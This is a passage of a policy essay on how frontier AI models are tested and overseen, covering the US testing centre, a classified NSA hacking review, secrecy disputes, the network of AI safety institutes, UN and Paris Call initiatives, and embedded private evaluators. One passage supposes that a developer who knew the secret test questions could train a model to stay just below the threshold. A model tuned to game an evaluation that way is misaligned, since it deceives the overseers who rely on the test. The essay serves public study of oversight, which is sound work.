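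The clause also divides the network, because the EU's AI Office has a legal duty to apply European rules to American developers, while the US center has a duty to oppose such rules when it considers them burdensome and unnecessary. The two can still agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, but they are likely to disagree about how to act on the result.

The same task includes working with another part of NIST to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This gives the center a reason to stay in the network and write the network's methods. Verdier expected weaker members of a network to accept the standard that powerful states prefer, and the network did base its 2026 guidance on an American draft. The mandate therefore fits premise 2 of the argument for gradual growth (comparable results support common standards) much better than premise 4 (states will grant authority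 once joint oversight is workable).

Officials had disliked regulation before Lutnick. Gina Raimondo praised voluntary testing in 2024 as a way to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", a phrase President Trump also used in an executive order on AI in June 2026. But Raimondo had also said that nobody should release a system that could not be certified as safe. Lutnick offered no such principle, so his speech would have given a later government that wanted joint oversight less to build on than hers.

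The White House expanded the center's work in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, then Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, called the plan a "roadmap to victory" in a race. Under the plan, the center was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and hold regular meetings where federal agencies and researchers could compare test methods. In international bodies, American officials were to promote approaches that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST later used almost the same words to explain the center's membership of the network.

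### New testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match its new instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. Reporters had learned the day before that officials were considering "pre-clearance", under which a developer would presumably need the government's approval to release a new model.

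By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need these versions because safeguards can hide a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon, and someone may later find a way around them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists can use secret information about weapons or computer networks.

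Experts from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute announced the task force in November 2024, the same week the international network launched, and was the first chair of both. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the original members as the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

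The United States thus built a domestic testing network alongside the international one and gave it much better access to models. TRAINS members can help evaluate unreleased models with their safeguards removed, while the ten members of the international network have mostly tested models that anyone could use. Unlike the international network, the domestic one is also under a single government that can settle disputes between its members.

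The center continued to work publicly on methods. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions an initiative on standards for AI agents and a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such evaluation methods could eventually let institutes in the network run each other's most sensitive tests without seeing the questions or copying the model.

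### The order of 2 June

Trump then ordered a review process, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out. Officials had 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers, which would work roughly as follows:

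1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of essential services.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides which models the order covers. The order does not name the center. The lead agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, on the process, but NIST's director is not listed among the officials the NSA's director consults about the threshold. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, pointed out that this gives the decision to an intelligence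 agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

The secrecy makes the American threshold hard to match with anyone else's. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the EU's published criteria. A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, but the American definition depends on what a finished or nearly finished model can do. A small model that was very good at hacking might be covered only in the United States, and a huge model that was bad at hacking might be covered only in Europe. European officials could not work out from public information why the NSA had included or excluded a particular model.

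The review is also narrow, because the classified test covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. Developers can decline to take part. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so Trump did not impose the pre-clearance his officials had reportedly considered a month earlier.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The framework contains several parts that a licensing system would need, including a definition of the models concerned, a way to test them and a review period. Congress could make participation compulsory without having to create these parts.

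Within two weeks of the order, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, which showed that it could restrict a model without a licensing system. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Developers that agree to "voluntary" tests know that the government can take such measures, which fits Araujo and colleagues' suggestion that the prospect of compulsion encourages cooperation. But the ban applied only to foreigners, whereas a joint regulator would have to decide whether a model was safe for people in every member country.

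### What the government kept secret

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that this was weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, although Trump had set the timetable in June. The White House confirmed that the framework existed and that it was discussing next steps, but did not publish the text. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, even though many details remained confidential.

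The participating companies know the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at AI Now, complained that if companies were building or testing something harmful, "we wouldn't know".

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the framework as "the rules by which the federal government now governs" the field. The group wanted the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* adds that it also asked for the contracts and the terms of access to models. The two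 sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House later refused to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. This is reasonable for the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to stay just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn from them which attacks worry the NSA most. The argument is weaker for the legal authority for the reviews and the terms on which companies take part, because disclosing these would not help anyone attack a computer.

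On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had also told the center to stop releasing reports on the abilities of leading models, citing several people familiar with the matter. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says this intensified a debate in Washington about who should assess powerful AI.

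One objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, who asked the White House in a letter on 26 June to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He based his argument on American competitiveness and did not mention the network or foreign institutes, but members of the network would also benefit from the publications.

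The halt was only partial. In July the center and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and in August NIST invited comments on its new method for designing evaluations. The government may still be willing to publish methods and the weaknesses of Chinese models while being much more guarded about American ones, but two publications are too few to be sure that this is the policy.

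Methods without results are of limited use to the network. Two institutes can check whether their tests agree only if each can see what the other found. They could exchange findings in private, as Britain and the United States have done, but most members have less access to American secrets than Britain has. Allen and Adamson's comparison with crash ratings also fits less well, because buyers cannot respond to a rating the government does not publish.

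### Money, leadership and independence

The center did this work with little money and frequent changes of leadership. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April 2026 and reportedly lost the post after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

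*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke published by ABC News, described the center's condition that November. By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the new name does not mean the center studies only machines cleverer than people. NIST's general web page on artificial intelligence, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new heading by the end of September.

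Burke put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Araujo and colleagues reported the same sum for 2024, before most of the 40 evaluations. The figure understates what the United States spends on testing AI, since the national laboratories and other agencies in TRAINS contribute their own experts and equipment. But with so small a budget the center depends on them, and it is in a poor position to insist on publishing what specialists borrowed from the security agencies find.

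The White House has also taken a larger part in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Two former officials told Burke anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

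Critics told Burke they feared that the administration might politicise decisions on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or alter and suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Burke reported no case in which officials had changed a result. However, if the center does not publish its results, outsiders are unlikely to notice a change.

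The opposite view is that a small office several levels below the president is easy to ignore, and that closeness to Trump could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. A tester who finds something alarming in an unreleased model needs to reach someone who can call the company's chief executive that day. The White House can also ask more of companies than NIST can. Britain made a similar choice when it moved its institute to the Cabinet Office.

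The promised influence is plausible, but the money had not arrived by November, about half a year after the White House began helping to run the center. Federal budgets move slowly, so the delay is only weak evidence that the money will never come. The center is also not the administration's only source of advice on AI. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI. The center will have to compete with the force and Clayton for Trump's attention.

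For other governments, the center's independence matters more than its influence. If Singapore or Canada relied on an American finding that a model was safe, it would want to know that nobody had softened the finding to help an American company. The center's mandate to promote American technology already gives them reason to question this, and reporting to the White House adds another.

Congress may establish the center in law, which would make it harder for a president to close or reorganise. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would do this and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The committee's vote was only an early stage, though, and a permanent testing office would still not be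 a regulator unless Congress also gave it power over companies.

### Work with the network and with Britain

Despite its instructions, the center has stayed in the network. It hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and supplied the draft behind the guidance of July 2026, though it took a smaller part in the later joint exercises. This is a sensible use of its time if the aim is to shape common methods, because a country can influence ten institutes with less effort by writing their guide than by running every test with them.

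The American institute's relations with the British institute are closer, but less equal than in 2024, when the two tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 side by side. The White House's request in September 2026 put the British testers behind US agencies, much as Trump's order puts the government first and chosen partners afterwards. The order does not mention foreign institutes, so even if they can be trusted partners, each gets access only if a company and the American government agree to include it.

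### Can more testing at home lead to oversight abroad?

The institute network could arguably become the nucleus of an international regulator. The government networks that Anne-Marie Slaughter described worked because officials had legal powers at home to act on what they had persuaded one another to do. American AI testers have no such powers, but the administration has moved some way towards creating them. Within a year of promising to free innovators from regulation, it had testing agreements with five leading developers and was designing a review of up to 30 days. After a serious accident, Congress could make that review compulsory. The United States would then have a regulator whose decisions other countries could recognise, and a practical interest in stopping developers from moving elsewhere. That regulator might press foreign agencies to acquire powers like its own, as the Securities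 and Exchange Commission once did.

On this view, the refusal of outside authority matters less than it seems to. Few governments agree to share a power before they have it. National aviation authorities in Europe, for example, certified aircraft under national law for years before EASA took over certifying designs.

One counterargument is that better testing at home could make the United States less willing to share authority, even as it made joint oversight more feasible. The American government can see most of the important models first, and other countries need its help to see them at all. If its own tests reveal a danger, it can act alone, warn its allies or keep the knowledge for its intelligence agencies. A joint regulator would add little to what it knows and would give foreigners a say over American companies.

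There is also little sign that the network caused the 2026 change. The executive order justifies the reviews on grounds of national security and American advantage, and it gives the main decisions to agencies outside the network. If Congress made the reviews compulsory, the regulator might well develop from the NSA's classified process. The center could still provide scientists and methods, but the regulator would have few of the center's ties with other countries.

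The second argument is stronger on present evidence. American policy has changed quickly enough since 2025 that it could change again, but so far the only change has been in how much the government wants to know about its own companies' models. Inviting a foreign institute to test a model during the 30-day review, with a right to object to its release, would be a sign of a broader change. But in September, the White House's request kept British testers out for 17 days.

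## Missing members and rival starting points for international oversight

Even if the United States came to favour joint oversight, a regulator built from the network would have no authority in China, whose companies make some of the most capable open models. During 2026, the United Nations, a French-led group of governments and the AI companies all proposed alternatives to the network for overseeing frontier models.

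### The states outside the network

The network's ten members include the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and countries with smaller developers, such as France and Canada. The most important missing country is China. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo) also counted the United Arab Emirates among the missing countries whose AI development was close to the frontier. No company is a member, and a government's membership places no duties on the companies in its territory.

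China's absence would limit what a regulator could achieve. The British institute estimates that leading Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap persisted and a regulator covering only the present members blocked the release of a model because it was too good at hacking, a Chinese company could publish a model of similar ability about half a year later, and anyone could download it. The regulator could therefore only delay the spread of the ability, though software companies could use that time to repair vulnerable programs.

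Members can test some Chinese models without China's help, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. But they have no right to examine a model that a Chinese company is still training, and they cannot order the company to change it.

When Adan and colleagues wrote in November 2024, China had no official national AI safety institute, but several organisations did similar work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab had developed OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry, tested models on its own platform. Tsinghua University had an institute for international AI governance whose leaders had repeatedly spoken about extreme risks. In February 2025, Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association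 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association links existing organisations and does not regulate companies.

The Chinese government introduced binding rules for generative AI in August 2023, mainly to control information, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It therefore has strong legal powers over its AI companies, unlike the governments of most network members. If it agreed to a limit on dangerous models, it could probably enforce that limit at home, though other countries would want to check that it did.

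India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, with the work spread across universities and other partners, but it has not joined the network. A regulator would need India more for its large market and influence than for its developers. The Carnegie Endowment described India as promoting a different regulatory model for the Global South, one that encourages domestic innovation while keeping citizens safe. If India stayed outside, other developing countries might have less reason to adopt the network's standards.

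### Whether to admit China

The case for a small, like-minded network rests on trust and speed. Adan and colleagues, whose paper the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published shortly before the San Francisco meeting, warned that new members might bring less expertise and weaker cybersecurity, and that a larger group could agree only on the lowest common denominator. Some methods for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks would be useful to an attacker, so they suggested limiting these to institutes whose countries already share intelligence.

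American policy makes China's admission harder still. Chinese officials would work alongside staff of the US center, whose job includes looking for back doors in Chinese models.

One argument for admitting China is that an AI-driven cyberattack or an engineered virus could harm every country, whichever company built the model. Adan and colleagues noted that China had been willing to discuss AI governance with other countries, and that wider membership would make the network's work more legitimate and its safety standards more consistent. Members would also reveal little by discussing methods with China, because they have already published most of their common methods. The July 2026 guidance and Britain's Inspect software are available to anyone.

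A regulator without China would also put its members at a competitive disadvantage, like the country in the earlier example that imposed a strict limit alone. Admitting China to technical discussions would not solve this, but it might help both sides agree on what they would be limiting and how to measure it.

### Associate and observer members

Adan and colleagues proposed a middle course, in which the network would have three tiers of membership.

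| Tier | Who could join | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or similar body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is new, or with which core members hesitate to work closely | Join working groups, use some resources and follow decisions without a vote |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities, companies and individual experts | Advise on particular projects |

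China could become an associate, much as Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at Bletchley Park. If members would not accept that, they could admit the Shanghai AI Lab or individual Chinese scientists as observers. Adan and colleagues favored short projects for this purpose because a failed collaboration would end when the project did. India might qualify for the core tier, since it has announced an institute.

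AI companies could also be observers if they had at least kept the voluntary safety commitments they made at the White House and in Seoul. Adan and colleagues wanted to keep companies out of groups that set the network's priorities, where they might steer the work in their own favour. They also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Companies had probably cooperated with the British and American governments because those governments could pressure them, which the network could not do.

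The scheme would suit a network that develops test methods better than it would suit a regulator, because a state without a vote has little reason to obey those with one. Adan and colleagues were not trying to design a regulator. They thought that members should let others decide how much risk is acceptable, and that a secretariat should not become an independent centre of power in the network's early years. They observed, however, that the secretariats of international organisations have sometimes grown.

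The members have not adopted the tiers, and by 2026 they had not admitted anyone new.

### The United Nations

The network may not need to include everyone if other institutions can fill the gaps. The Carnegie Endowment predicted a "regime complex" for AI, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no single one in charge. Climate policy already works this way, with UN treaties, a scientific panel, several funds and smaller groups of governments. This arrangement lets a few countries move ahead on one problem while almost all discuss another, and it can start without a treaty. But it also leaves gaps, and governments can favour whichever forum has the weakest requirements.

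The United Nations has the widest membership of any possible starting point. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every country, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined an international discussion of AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). On the opening day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in which it warned that safeguards were falling behind the technology (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence, but they cannot require anything of companies or states.

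Guterres went further on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he called on governments to develop "within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

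Guterres's plan has much the same parts as the argument for gradual growth, from common tests to oversight, but governments would negotiate them together instead of waiting for one to lead to the next. This avoids relying on technical cooperation to create political will, though it requires a great deal of it at the outset.

There is little sign of that yet. Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by the Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead. When Guterres spoke, he was due to leave office at the end of December, and governments had not chosen his successor. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

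The UN also has no testing teams like the institutes'. Just before the summit, its scientific panel published a brief on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many of them. The network had found the same problem in its ten-language exercise, so the two could help each other on this. Adan and colleagues expected the network to supply technical expertise and speed, and the UN to supply legitimacy and a place for countries the network leaves out.

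According to AllAfrica, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers of AI to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". A small country could write this into its own law without waiting for a treaty. But a company might stop selling there, so the demand would be more likely to succeed if many small countries made it.

### The Paris Call

European governments have come closer to proposing a joint overseer. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The Commission belongs to the network, so at least one member has now publicly supported considering such a body.

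On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four people from civil society among the first signatories. The slightly later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of governments to nine. Of these, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are in the network. The United States and China did not sign. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Google and Meta are on neither list. Two weeks after the launch, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

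The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and recognise that the network can help make test methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which might hold testing tools and stress-test results. If they do, institutes outside the network could check and reuse its members' work.

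The Paris Call leaves authority with each country. Companies are to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' supervision. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training. Governments and companies agreed to explore whether an international mechanism for handling incidents would help. The document contains no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objecting that the call lacks teeth.

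Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market. The Venice scientists had suggested something similar. Such a requirement would give the Paris Call real force if large markets adopted it, but France could not easily impose it alone, because it shares a single market and an AI law with the rest of the European Union. The United States would probably object.

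### Auditors and embedded evaluators

AI companies have meanwhile agreed to let private organisations inspect them. On 29 September 2026, several American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards.

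Some companies have also begun to embed evaluators, giving outsiders much the same access as their own staff. Before that, outside evaluators commonly had limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They pointed out that even the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means.

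In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised a similar arrangement in September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's promise of employee-level access.

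The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, had set out what it thought such arrangements required. More than 100 people signed its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the NSA. They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, control what they write, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
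2. Each company should have several evaluators with different expertise, who can say openly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against them, for example through lawsuits, and their funding should survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

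These conditions would remove many of the obstacles that Charnock and colleagues described. But access alone does not show that a model is safe. Brookings, an American think tank, made this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with a desk at the company may still use a weak test or run out of time. In the network's first joint exercise, the three teams had equal access but got different scores. The letter's demand for published methods is therefore at least as important as its demand for access.

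The independence of private evaluators is also in dispute. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the forum's own standard for outside evaluations, does too little about conflicts of interest. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The siblings had earlier asked their father to invest in the company, and the sister offers her brother a much better paid job while he is testing its models. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.

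*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

One of Bak-Coleman's objections applies to governments too. An evaluator who hopes that a company will invite it back has a reason to be lenient, and conflict-of-interest policies don't remove that reason. Most of the network's institutes also rely on companies for access. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law, regardless of its previous findings about the company.

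### Whether private testing would replace state testing

Governments could use private evaluators' work. The network's members wrote their July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, so METR in California and an institute in Singapore could use the same methods. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, is already developing tests for the US center and the EU's AI Office. AI institutes could also supervise private evaluators, much as public bodies supervise testing laboratories under Common Criteria, though someone would first have to give them that job.

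Reports from private evaluators might reach foreign governments more easily than official American ones. Administration officials reportedly told the US center to stop publishing reports on leading models, while METR can publish its findings on Anthropic with some redactions. An institute in Japan or Kenya could learn from such a report without negotiating access to a model or American secrets.

The evaluators who signed the forum's letter called embedded evaluation a complement to broader scrutiny and wanted the conditions for it to be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced". Enforcement would require a public authority. The AI Office could act on an outside evaluator's findings in Europe, but in the United States, companies and politicians could cite outside evaluators as a reason not to create a regulator.

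Some testing would have to remain with governments in any case, because it requires secret information about weapons.

The four possible starting points differ most in their membership and skills.

| | Membership | Technical skill | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Ten members, including the US and the EU but not China or India | Strong in a few members; common methods and joint tests | None of its own; the AI Office has powers under EU law |
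| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Dialogue open to every country | Expert assessments, but no testing teams | None; the Security Council could act, subject to vetoes |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by Macron's count; not the US or China | Depends on the network and other evaluators | None; left to national authorities |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Several leading American companies | Strong, with deep access in some companies | None; based on voluntary agreements |

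The network's members have run tests together, which gives it an advantage over the UN and the Paris Call. Some members can also use government secrets, which gives it an advantage over private evaluators. Unlike the Paris Call, the network includes the United States. It lacks the UN's breadth and the close access that METR has at Anthropic.

An international regulator could draw on embedded evaluators to discover dangers, the institutes to check the findings with common methods, and national authorities to act on them. The UN could give countries outside the network a say in the rules. This arrangement would be closer to the Carnegie Endowment's regime complex than to a regulator growing out of the network, but the network would still supply many of the methods.

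None of these arrangements yet covers the developers in China. The companies preparing to hire auditors under the White House Accord are all American, and no Chinese company was among the first signatories in Paris. The UN dialogue can include Chinese officials, but it cannot give anyone access to a Chinese company's unreleased models.
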